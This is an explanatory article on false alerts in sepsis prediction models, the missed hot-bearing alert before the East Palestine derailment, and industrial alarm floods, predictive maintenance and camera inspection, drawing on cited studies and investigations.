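The PPV in the table is a generous measure because it counts each flagged patient once and treats the alert as correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. The next column uses a stricter measure, which counts every 15-minute score above the threshold as an alert and treats it as correct only if sepsis began within four hours. By that measure, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts for each true case. Few hospitals would show staff all of those alerts, but the stricter figures are more relevant to someone deciding whether to go to the bedside now.

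The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the model's performance. In a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

The timing of alerts appears to have improved in the second version. In the cases it caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. The true lead may be shorter, because a nurse can be worried about a patient for some time before anyone orders a test. The alerts were also live, and the study's definition of sepsis required someone to have ordered cultures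 and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could have looked correct partly for that reason. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version was introduced.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, by running a tuned copy of the second version without showing anyone the scores. The model's AUROC of 0.89 did not fall when they used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. However, a separate measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, improved in that last test, so it is unclear how much the model still depends on the staff's own suspicions.

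Their test also showed how much the number of false alerts depends on the definition of sepsis. Of the same 198,494 encounters, 5,832 met the definition that Epic used to develop the model, but only 2,366 met the one that American hospitals use for quality reporting. With thresholds that balanced misses against false alerts, the PPV was 11.4% under Epic's definition and 6.8% under the quality-reporting definition. Whether a nurse was right to dismiss an alert could therefore depend on which definition is used.

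### Six false alerts or twenty-four

A hospital can get very different results from the same scores depending on whether it counts patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes running the second version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. The threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction.

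The count by patient uses one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. For the count by prediction, the researchers checked each patient every hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight.

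A patient might set off alerts on Monday and Tuesday, then develop sepsis a few hours after a third alert on Wednesday. The count by patient would include one success and leave out the first two alerts, which the nurses on duty would remember as false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alert, because they went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

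If a hospital uses the alert once per stay, to put a patient on a watch list, the count by patient is reasonable. But if a nurse has to respond each time the alert appears, the count by prediction is much closer to the nurse's experience.

Hospitals often reduce repeat alerts by muting a patient's alert for some hours after it appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think this is because patients who develop sepsis often set off false alerts earlier in their stay, and the muting that follows blocks later alerts that would have been correct. For example, a nurse might respond to an alert at 8 a.m. and correctly find no sepsis, but the system would then stay silent until 4 p.m., even if the patient began to deteriorate at noon.

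The harm to patients may be smaller than the drop in AUROC suggests, since a nurse who has just had an alert about a patient may watch that patient more closely. This would only happen if the nurse were still concerned after finding nothing wrong. Wong and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour muting rule and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low, so the remaining alerts were no more trustworthy.

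The Tufts researchers tested the model as Epic supplies it, without tuning it to their patients, and they expect that tuning would have improved the results. The silent test at Mass General Brigham supports this. The tuned version there had an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the next eight hours, compared with 0.62 at Tufts. Tuning may not explain the whole gap, because the two teams counted predictions somewhat differently and studied different patients.

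Local tuning is also Epic's main reply to its critics. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review of outside tests in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for tuning it to each site. The results from the four health systems support the claim that the newer model ranks patients better. But even after all four had tuned it, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold produced a PPV above 50%, even those so high that few patients reached them.

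### What clinicians know that the score does not

With odds like these, it is mostly up to bedside staff to find the real cases. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital with a different sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see," and several interviewees stressed how much they learned from seeing and talking to the patient.

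A nurse can see that a patient has turned grey, or hear from a daughter that her father is not making sense today. The nurse may also know a harmless reason for an alarming number, such as that a patient with a fast pulse has just walked back from the bathroom. A model that works from the record has this information only if someone enters it in a form the model can use. Dutta and colleagues suggest that language models could extract some of it from written notes, including signs of confusion or a suspected infection. But a suspicion in a doctor's note is the doctor's own judgement, so a score that uses it could double count that judgement, as could a score based on antibiotic orders.

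The clinicians wanted to check alerts for themselves, so at their request the developers of TREWS made the system wait before alerting until there was a sign of organ dysfunction that staff could confirm at the bedside. This rules out warnings given hours before any symptoms, which could be the most valuable kind. But a nurse who responded to such a warning would find a patient who looked well, as after a false alarm. Henry and colleagues warn that staff may reject predictions that come too early to verify, and trust the system less afterwards.

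Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. This rate is not directly comparable with the much lower PPV of Epic's model, because TREWS issued alerts only after organ dysfunction, and the clinicians who judged them already knew that the system had flagged the patient.

Most of the people interviewed trusted TREWS without understanding how it worked, and some wrongly believed that it compared readings with fixed limits. They had learned when to rely on it by watching how it behaved with different patients. Several worried about colleagues relying on it too much. One had seen people stop examining patients themselves and let a tool make the decision. When asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some said evidence from clinical trials, and others said seeing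 a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

### Whether the alerts save lives

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth having if checking it is quick and the occasional correct one saves a life. The largest study of outcomes followed TREWS across the same five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19% lower in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

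That comparison is between prompt and slow responses to an alert, not between hospitals with and without alerts. Nobody assigned the responses at random, and wards where staff confirm alerts quickly may also have more staff or better routines, which would help their patients anyway. The result is good evidence that an alert is of little use unless someone acts on it, but weaker evidence that the alert itself saves lives.

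Researchers have evaluated COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction system developed at the University of California San Diego, in a before-and-after study. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains the system's unusual way of reducing false alarms. When a patient's data differ too much from the cases it was trained on, or seem to contain errors, the system labels the patient "indeterminate" instead of giving a prediction.

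Boussina and colleagues introduced the sepsis alert system COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it alerted nurses, who decided whether to involve a doctor. It sent about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses replied to more than half of them that they would notify a doctor immediately. Patients whose nurses gave that reply received antibiotics sooner. Over five months, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%, a difference the researchers equate to 22 additional survivors.

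The expected figure came from a statistical model of what would have happened without COMPOSER. The death rate before the system arrived was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on whether the death rate would otherwise have risen, as the model predicted. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Staff also recorded more sepsis, about 7.9 cases a day compared with 7.2 before. The alerts may have led them to identify milder cases, although patients were about as ill on average in both periods. The researchers say the study cannot establish cause and effect.

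Randomised trials would be more convincing, but they are few and mostly small. Boussina and colleagues describe one with 142 patients, in which fewer people died when staff had a machine-learning alert. They also mention a randomised project at a single centre, where patients in the group with Epic's alert spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. There is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment than that they improve survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial that assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, to an alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care.

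Faster treatment has not always led to a clear fall in deaths. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined an alert in two children's emergency departments that prompted staff to briefly discuss the patient together. After the departments introduced it, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, but there were so few deaths that the difference could have been due to chance.

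Most of this research concerns patients who had sepsis. But alerts typically flag several patients without sepsis for each one who has it, and some of those without it will receive unnecessary antibiotics or tests. Boussina and colleagues did not measure what happened to such patients in San Diego, so their estimate of lives saved does not include any harm from false alerts.

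## The overheating wheel bearing before the East Palestine derailment

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, 41 minutes after a trackside detector had sent an alert about the wheel bearing that failed. The one analyst on duty had not noticed the alert. Alerts about overheating bearings are also hard to check. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can go and look at the patient, but a railway analyst may be hundreds of miles from the train, and the only way to examine the bearing is usually to stop the train and send someone along it on foot.

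Thirty-eight of the train's 149 cars derailed. Three tank cars of flammable or combustible liquid broke open and fed a fire, and the authorities evacuated an area with about 2,100 residents for five days. Two federal agencies investigated: the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules.

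### How the railroad measured and sorted heat

Bearings carry a car's weight while letting its axles turn. When the parts inside one start to rub together, friction heats them and breaks down the lubricant, which causes more friction. Eventually the parts seize, the end of the axle fails and the car loses its support. The Federal Railroad Administration explains in its accident report of July 2024 how hot bearing detectors are meant to catch this early. Infrared sensors beside the track read the temperature of each bearing as it rolls past, and the system compares it with the temperature of the air. A healthy bearing usually reads 20 to 25°F above the air around it. (All the bearing temperatures below are in degrees Fahrenheit above the surrounding air.)

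Norfolk Southern's system divided unusual readings into two classes. An absolute alert, which most railroads call a critical alert, went straight to the crew as an automated radio message, and also to a help desk. Every other alert went only to the help desk, so the crew would learn of it only if the analyst there, or someone the analyst had told, contacted them. Keppen, in *The 65-Degree Question*, a commentary by a retired locomotive engineer and union official, lists the responses that the railroad required to high readings, and the regulator's report gives the rules for trends:

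| What the detectors found | Who received the alert | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F | Crew and help desk | Remove the car from the train |
| 170 to 200°F | Help desk | Stop and inspect |
| 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Help desk | Stop and inspect |
| Rising heat over several detectors (code 853) | Help desk | Talk to the crew, email the operations centre, inspect |
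| One sudden rise (code 953) | Help desk | Monitor, talk to the crew, email the operations centre |

Engineers had chosen the limits, and the trend alerts came from rules that compared a bearing's latest reading with its earlier ones, so no modern learned model was involved. But as with an AI model's alert, the analyst received a message about an unusual reading that might or might not come from a failing part, and had to decide whether it justified stopping a train. A learned model might have chosen better readings to flag, but someone would still have had to notice its alerts, and the railroad would still have needed a rule for responding to them.

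### Three readings

Between 2:45 p.m. and 7:47 p.m., the train passed nine detectors, which recorded the bearing at 21 to 44°F. The last of these, at Sebring, Ohio, recorded 38°F. At 8:13 p.m., the next detector, about 11 miles further on at Salem, recorded 103°F. The system sent the help desk a code 953 alert. It did not alert the crew, because 103°F was well below every limit for a single reading.

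A security camera on a building near the track in Salem recorded fire and sparks coming from the bearing. A camera in New Waterford recorded it glowing at 8:46. The railroad did not own the cameras and had no access to the footage until after the accident.

The train reached the East Palestine detector, 19 miles beyond Salem, at 8:52. The bearing's temperature reading was now 253°F, and the crew received the radio alarm at 8:53:19. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal. The train derailed 64 seconds after the alarm.

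*The Railway Safety Act of 2026*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of proposed legislation, accurately says that three detectors showed the bearing "getting increasingly hotter", but the warning was less clear at the time than this suggests. The 38°F reading at Sebring was lower than the 44°F recorded five hours earlier, and nobody would have taken it for a sign of trouble. Before the critical alarm, the only sign of a trend was the jump between Sebring and Salem. A rule that requires several rising readings works for a bearing that deteriorates slowly, but this one went from an ordinary reading to a critical alarm with only one reading in between.

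The jump was still striking compared with the bearing's own history. Its first nine readings had all fallen within a range of 23°F, and then its temperature rose by 65°F between one detector and the next. Keppen asks whether a rise like that should be enough to stop a train, regardless of the reading itself. It is a good question because a fixed limit of 170°F does not distinguish a bearing that has always run at 100°F from one that has just reached 100°F. But even a very unusual jump may not be dangerous, so before stopping every train after a rise of 65°F, a railroad would need to know how often such rises happen without the bearing failing.

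### One analyst for the whole network

Norfolk Southern staffed the help desk around the clock with one analyst at a time, who worked a 12-hour shift from home and monitored alerts from the entire network. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), the analyst on duty that night had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks and often rushed to get his lunch and return. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called this "certainly not a way to run a railroad."

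The analyst told the regulator's investigators that at about 8:13 his attention was split between three absolute alerts on other trains, and that he did not notice the alert from Salem. He was giving priority to the alerts the system had ranked as most urgent, which is what the ranking was for, so this was not clearly a case of alert fatigue. The trouble was that he had no colleague to look at the rest, and the railroad had no procedure for passing an alert to someone else if the analyst did not respond.

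Noticing the alert might not have changed anything. The Los Angeles Times reports that under the railroad's rules nobody would have acted on a single elevated reading. The Federal Railroad Administration gives a slightly different account, in which the analyst should have monitored the bearing, talked to the crew and emailed the operations centre. But the rules set no deadline for any of this and did not specify what the operations centre should do with the email. Both accounts agree that a code 953 alert did not require anyone to stop the train. An inspection would have required a code 853 alert, which is based on readings from several detectors, and the next detector was at East Palestine.

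An analyst who followed the procedure promptly might have told the crew that one bearing was running warm, and the train could have carried on. The crew might have decided to stop anyway, and would have had more than half an hour to do so. The regulator concluded that if the rules had required a stop after the Salem alert, the crew might have found the failing bearing in time. It named the help desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing causes. A second analyst would have made it more likely that someone saw the alert, but the procedure still would not have required a stop.

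### What the safety board found

The NTSB (2024) found that one of the main safety issues in the accident was the trackside monitoring's failure to diagnose the hot bearing in time. The board did not blame the crew. Video and audio from the locomotive's recorders confirmed that they were alert and had responded appropriately to the alarm. The board recommended that the government make such recorders compulsory, but by February 2025 the US Department of Transportation had not replied.

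The board found that the Salem reading was misleadingly low. But the regulator had tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine with the railroad and the manufacturer, and concluded that they were working as designed. Both findings can be right because the sensors measure heat at the surface of a bearing, while the damage develops inside it. A correctly calibrated detector can therefore report a modest temperature for a bearing that is already on fire. An analyst who saw "103°F" on the screen could not have known that there were flames, though someone beside the track could have seen them.

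The safety board also criticized the distance between detectors, the alarm thresholds and the staffing of the help desk. Distance matters a great deal when the rules require waiting for a second reading. The detectors at Salem and East Palestine were 19 miles apart, and the train took 39 minutes to travel between them. A detector 15 miles beyond Salem would have been almost exactly where the New Waterford camera recorded the bearing glowing, eight minutes before the derailment. It would probably have given the crew time to stop if its reading was high enough to trigger the radio alarm.

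A limit of 100°F would have caught this bearing at Salem, but the board said research would have to show whether lower thresholds would improve safety. Data from one accident can't show how many trains with sound bearings a lower limit would also stop.

### What the stops found in 2022

Norfolk Southern's figures for 2022, which an editor's note to Keppen's article sets out, give some idea of the numbers involved. The detectors sent headquarters 2.2 billion bearing temperature readings that year, or about 3 million for each 12-hour shift at the help desk. Trains stopped in two ways, either because a detector set off an alarm or because trend analysis at the help desk led to a stop before any alarm:

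| | Detector alarms | Trend analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Trains stopped | 618 | 876 |
| Cars removed from trains | 84 | 158 |
| Cars removed per 100 stops | 14 | 18 |

Trend analysis therefore accounted for 158 of the 242 cars removed, or about 65%. The railroad took these cars out of service before a bearing had become hot enough to set off an alarm. If all 158 removals followed one of the 876 stops based on trends, those stops were also slightly more likely than alarms to end with the removal of a car. The help desk's work was therefore valuable, despite its failure at East Palestine.

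Some stops that did not lead to a car's removal still involved real faults. Of the 618 stops after detector alarms, 181 involved damaged equipment that the railroad dealt with without removing the car. In another 353, someone "resolved" the issue and the train went on. Those 353 may include both real faults and false alarms.

The closest figure to a false-alarm count is the 308 inspections that found no problem. If all of them followed stops based on trends, 35% of those stops found nothing. If they were spread across all 1,494 stops, the share would be 21%. The note does not make clear which is right, and under the first reading 410 stops based on trends would still have no recorded outcome. Either share would be far lower than the proportion of false alerts that most of the sepsis systems produced. But nobody can tell how many of the 242 removed cars would have reached their destinations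 safely, so the removals do not prove that failures were prevented.

The editor's note then divides the 242 removals by the 2.2 billion readings and puts the odds of a derailment like East Palestine at "one in a million". The division gives about one in 9 million. More importantly, it does not measure the risk of a derailment, because the 242 cars are ones the railroad caught and the readings count the same bearings many times. The East Palestine bearing had eleven readings that afternoon and evening.

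The safety board was right to be careful about thresholds, because there are so many readings that a small change could cause many more stops. In 2022 there was about one stop for every 1.5 million readings. If a lower threshold stopped a train for one more reading in every million, it would add 2,200 stops a year and more than double the total. Each stop delays the train and may hold up others behind it while a crew member walks back to find the right axle. The East Palestine train was 9,309 feet long, so walking from the locomotive to its last car would have meant covering nearly two miles, possibly in the dark. The extra stops might still be worth it to prevent one accident like East Palestine, but nobody can judge that without knowing how many failing bearings they would catch.

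### Changes to staffing and rules

Within a month of the accident, the Federal Railroad Administration (2023) issued a nonbinding safety advisory. It recommended that railroads review their thresholds for inspections, consider using real-time trends as grounds for an inspection, and train the people who look after the detectors. In a follow-up later that year, the agency raised concerns about how reliably Norfolk Southern monitored its bearing data and acted on it. By June 2024 the railroad had put two people on duty at the help desk and was trying for three, according to the Los Angeles Times.

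Another derailment, at Elliston, Virginia, in July 2023, showed that the railroad could respond badly even after people had confirmed an alert. The NTSB found that the crew knew they had an overheated bearing but did not leave the car at the nearest suitable place, and that they were told to proceed at track speed. Neither federal rules nor the railroad's own limited the speed of a train with a hot bearing. On 7 July, Norfolk Southern issued new instructions for responding to hot bearing detectors.

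Federal law has changed more slowly. The Senate Commerce Committee pointed out in 2026 that the Department of Transportation still did not require railroads to have hot bearing detectors. Nor did it regulate where railroads put them, how often railroads inspected them or when railroads had to stop a train. The Railway Safety Act of 2026 would introduce requirements for detectors. According to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included in transportation*, President Trump endorsed the measure and a House committee approved it as part of a larger transport bill, despite the railroads' objections to its cost.

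*Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2026* describes a provision that would require detectors to be no more than about 15 miles apart on average. That may help on lines with few detectors, but Norfolk Southern's average in 2022 was already 14 miles. A line could meet the requirement and still have a 19-mile gap, and the requirement would not determine how an analyst should respond to one high reading.

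### AI inspection of passing trains

Norfolk Southern has also added detectors that do use learned models. Its inspection portals, developed with the Georgia Tech Research Institute, photograph trains from every side as they pass at up to 60 miles per hour. AI software then looks for mechanical defects, which takes a few minutes according to Georgia Tech's *Digital Inspection Portal Uses AI and Machine Vision to Examine Moving Trains* (2024). The railroad built the first portal in 2023 in Leetonia, Ohio, between Salem and East Palestine. Seven are in operation at six locations, according to Railway Age's *Next-Level Safety and Efficiency*.

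The software sends its results to the railroad's operations centre, where specialists review them. If a defect is severe, the railroad can stop the train immediately. The reviewer has a picture of the part, which the analyst in 2023 did not. A photograph is also a different kind of evidence from a surface temperature, so it offers a more independent check. A portal might still have missed the East Palestine bearing, which may have looked normal until shortly before Salem.

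Automation World's *Norfolk Southern Shows How AI-Powered Vision Systems Are Revolutionizing Industrial Inspection* gives the railroad's count of mechanical defects found by the portals in 2024: more than 25,000, of which 87 were severe enough to need immediate action. A Norfolk Southern manager told Vision Systems Design that the algorithms had "very low false alarms", and Progressive Railroading's *Why is NS high on AI?* describes a low false alarm rate for more than 40 algorithms, but neither source gives a figure for false alarms.

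A low false-positive rate could still mean a lot of work for the reviewers, because each portal takes about 1,000 images of every car. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 10,000, a train as long as the one at East Palestine would produce about 15 false alerts each time it passed a portal. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many flags the specialists reject for each defect they confirm, and how many defects turn up later on cars the software had cleared.

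The same gap affects the railroad's newer system for finding cracked wheels. Trains' *Norfolk Southern, Georgia Tech develop AI-powered wheel defect detector* reports that better camera angles and lighting help it tell cracks from grease, dirt and water, "dramatically reducing false positives". The improvement is plausible, since a dark streak of grease can look very like a crack, but the article gives no false-positive rate from before or after. According to Previch's *Introducing the Wheel Integrity System*, the system has already found a serious casting flaw in a wheel set from an outside supplier, and the railroad planned to expand it in 2026.

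## Alarm floods and false rejects in plants and factories

The analyst who missed the East Palestine alert was dealing with three other alerts at the time. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two control room operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The investigation report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gave that count and also found that 87% of the 2,040 alarms in the control system were classed as high priority, so the operators could not use the priorities to decide which to look at first.

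A lightning storm that morning had started a fire and disrupted several parts of the refinery. While the operators tried to steady the plant, a valve at the outlet of one vessel stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded. Twenty-six people were hurt, none seriously.

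The operators needed to work out where the liquid was going. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* notes that the control panel graphics gave no overview of the process. An overview might have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, which would have cast doubt on whether the "open" valve was really open. Instead, the operators had a growing list of symptoms. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, because staff also tried to keep the unit running when, according to HSE, they should have shut it down.

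An alarm in a flood like this can be accurate but useless. The pressure in a vessel may really be too high, but an operator learns little from the tenth alarm caused by a fault that nobody has found. Over-flagging in a plant therefore includes both false positives and redundant true alarms set off by the same fault.

### How a plant ends up with too many alarms

When a pump stops, the flow downstream falls, the tank upstream fills, the tank downstream empties, and a heater with too little liquid passing through it gets hot. If each reading has its own alarm limit, the control room receives at least four alarms about one pump. Experienced operators cope by ignoring most of them. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes research from 1972 in which seven alarms appeared at once. The skilled operator never seemed to use more than four, and often used one, before checking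 a few chosen readings against the most likely causes.

An alarm can also switch on and off many times in a minute when a reading hovers around its limit, for example if the limit is 100°C and the temperature wavers between 99.8°C and 100.2°C. Engineers call this chattering. The usual remedies are a short delay before the alarm sounds, or a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the reading has fallen clearly below the limit (to 98°C, say).

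Engineers can also set limits too close to normal operation. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tested failure-prediction software on a compressed-air system from the shipbuilder Fincantieri, with thresholds from 1.5 to 10.5. Only values between about 7.5 and 9 gave a good balance between catching failures and limiting false alarms, and the researchers list this sensitivity to the threshold as a weakness of their method.

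Alarms have also become very easy to add. When each one was a light on a control room panel, it needed wiring and a space on the board, and adding one sometimes meant removing another. With computerised controls, an engineer only had to type in a limit, and some installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range out of habit. Each new sensor or predictive model brings its own alerts. A plant with 5,000 sensors that each give one false alert a month will have a false alert about every nine minutes.

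### The targets for alarm rates

The leading guide to preventing alarm floods is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. It first appeared in 1999, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). The current fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). People who use alarm systems wrote the guide with advice from HSE. EEMUA describes two later standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, as aligned with it.

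IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, puts the main targets side by side. They apply to large plants with a central control room:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
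| Share of time in a flood (more than 10 alarms in ten minutes) | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | under 5 (ISA-18.2) or under 10 (EEMUA 191) | more than 20 |
| Priority of the alarms that sound | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | no figure |

The first target assumes that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading start to recover. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. At Milford Haven, two people received alarms at a rate of about 250 per ten minutes.

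Chemical Engineering says the committees based these numbers largely on their member companies' practical experience, and recommends them as a starting point. They are not precise measurements of human ability, but they were achievable early on. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that during normal operation, about a third met the target of less than one alarm in ten minutes. Another quarter had between one and two, and the remaining roughly 40% exceeded the level the guide considers manageable.

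Averages are also a weak test of how an alarm system performs in an emergency. Eleven minutes is less than 1% of a day, so a plant could have a flood like Milford Haven's and still meet the target for time in flood. Spread over a month, those 275 alarms would raise the average by only about 0.06 per ten minutes. The flood would breach only the limit on the worst ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly argues that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most.

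The targets don't measure whether the alarms are correct, either, so a plant could meet all of them with mostly false alarms. But the rate does limit how many false alerts a detector can produce before its operators run out of time. The imaginary factory detector, with 209 alerts in an eight-hour shift, would produce more than four every ten minutes, over twice the rate that counts as poor under the guidance.

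HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* offers a better test, which is whether each alarm has a defined response and leaves the operator enough time to carry it out. If nobody can say what the operator should do, the plant can record the event without sounding an alarm. Fixing a few bad alarms can also help. In a dissertation on a site that had never managed its alarms systematically, Snelgar identified the worst alarms over six months and estimated that fixing their causes could cut the alarm rate by 40%.

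### Predicting failures before they happen

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to warn staff that a machine is likely to fail, so they can repair it at a convenient time. False alerts cost money even when production continues, because someone has to investigate a machine that works.

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system with a high share of correct alerts. Its learned model predicts failures of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, in industrial computer clusters. The model uses temperatures, power draw and error counts, and its developers retrain it on the most recent 100 days of data. Because staff may have to respond to an alert by moving work to other machines, running diagnostics and inspecting the hardware by hand, the developers chose a threshold that favoured correct alerts and kept only the first high-confidence alert for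 each machine within 48 hours. Engineers confirmed 40 of the 50 remaining alerts, a PPV of 80%.

That is an impressive figure for a rare problem, but a count of alerts doesn't show how many processors failed without triggering an alert. A strict threshold suits a data centre that can move work off a broken machine, but it would be a worse choice for a pressure vessel, where a single miss could kill someone.

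Older monitoring systems in heavy industry usually favour sensitivity. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, interviewed analysts from two large process companies in northern Sweden and a supplier of monitoring equipment. The systems there rarely miss a fault, but fewer than 20% of their alarms are informative. Faulty cables and sensors are a major source of the uninformative ones. An alarm can also go off when nothing is broken, because an operator has knocked a cable or moved strongly magnetic material close to a sensor.

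The researchers built an AI agent using a language model and a paper mill's records. For each new vibration recording, software finds the five most similar recordings from other machines and the notes analysts wrote about those machines at the time. The agent reads the notes, goes through the data day by day, and decides whether to raise an alarm. A second AI agent compared its conclusions with the analysts' notes and judged 92 of 130 correct, including 20 that were only partly correct.

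An experienced analyst then reviewed the first ten cases. In two of them, the AI grader had marked the agent wrong because the agent found nothing critical but staff carried out maintenance. The analyst disagreed, since the maintenance was regularly scheduled and there was no bearing fault to find. The grader made this error because it did not have the maintenance schedule.

Löwenmark and colleagues also tested the agent on 20 sets of recordings made just after staff had replaced a part, when most machines should have been healthy. The agent raised one false alarm. That is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably, and the agent had not yet taken over any of the mill's alarms.

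Staff elsewhere have dealt with excess warnings by sorting them. Operators in the chassis division of a German carmaker pooled and prioritised the warnings from a predictive maintenance system whose many false positives had become a burden, according to Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes software that does some of this sorting at electricity production sites. It ranks deviations and sends experts a daily report of the most serious ones, which they confirm or reject. The experts said this made their triage more efficient. A daily report only works for faults that develop slowly, and the East Palestine bearing, for example, would have failed long before anyone read the report.

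### Cameras that reject good parts

In camera inspection, a false positive is a good part that the system classifies as defective, known as a false reject or false call. Factories usually prefer false rejects to missed defects because rejected parts are the only ones a person might check again.

Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, studied camera inspection of soldering on circuit boards. The camera system measures each soldered joint against limits set by a test engineer, and any board that fails goes to an operator at a manual station. In their dataset, about 99% of the flagged cases were false calls, so the operator had to spot roughly one bad joint in every hundred flagged.

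The two researchers tested whether a learned model could remove some of the false calls before they reached the operator. They decided in advance that the model had to remove at least 40% of the false calls and miss no more than 1% of the real defects. They did not judge the models by accuracy, because dismissing every flag would have been 99.2% accurate.

Two kinds of model met both conditions, on average, in an ordinary test. The researchers then ran them on later data from the same production, divided into five periods:

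| Model | False calls removed in the test | Defects missed in the test | False calls removed later | Defects missed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random forest | 80% | 0.8% | 42–78% | 5–9% |
| Random forest | 90% | 1.0% | 40–76% | 10–15% |

The models failed in the first period after the training data. Production had changed over time, but the test examples were drawn at random from the same months as the training data, so the test did not show how the models would handle later changes. If 1,000 joints were flagged in that period and eight were defective, the random forest would have saved the operator about 660 checks and missed roughly one of the eight defects. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the board will be used.

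Such a model saves money by sending fewer cases to the operator, but the operator's decisions are the only record of which flags were real. If the model starts to miss more defects, the factory may not find out until a customer finds one. Pfab and Rothering suggest sending the operator a random sample of the dismissed cases anyway. Other filters may do better than theirs. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites several that greatly reduced false alarms, but it also warns that aggressive filtering can suppress genuine defects.

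Live trials can also show supervisors where false rejects are concentrated. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports a pilot on a working assembly line at the Silverline factory, where a robot arm moved a camera over kitchen hood panels. The defect detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false rejects of white panels. If 3 in every 100 panels had a real defect, and the detector made 14 false rejects and missed 1 defect, it would reject seven good panels for every bad one. A supervisor who knew about the problem with white panels could be more suspicious of rejects in that colour than in others.

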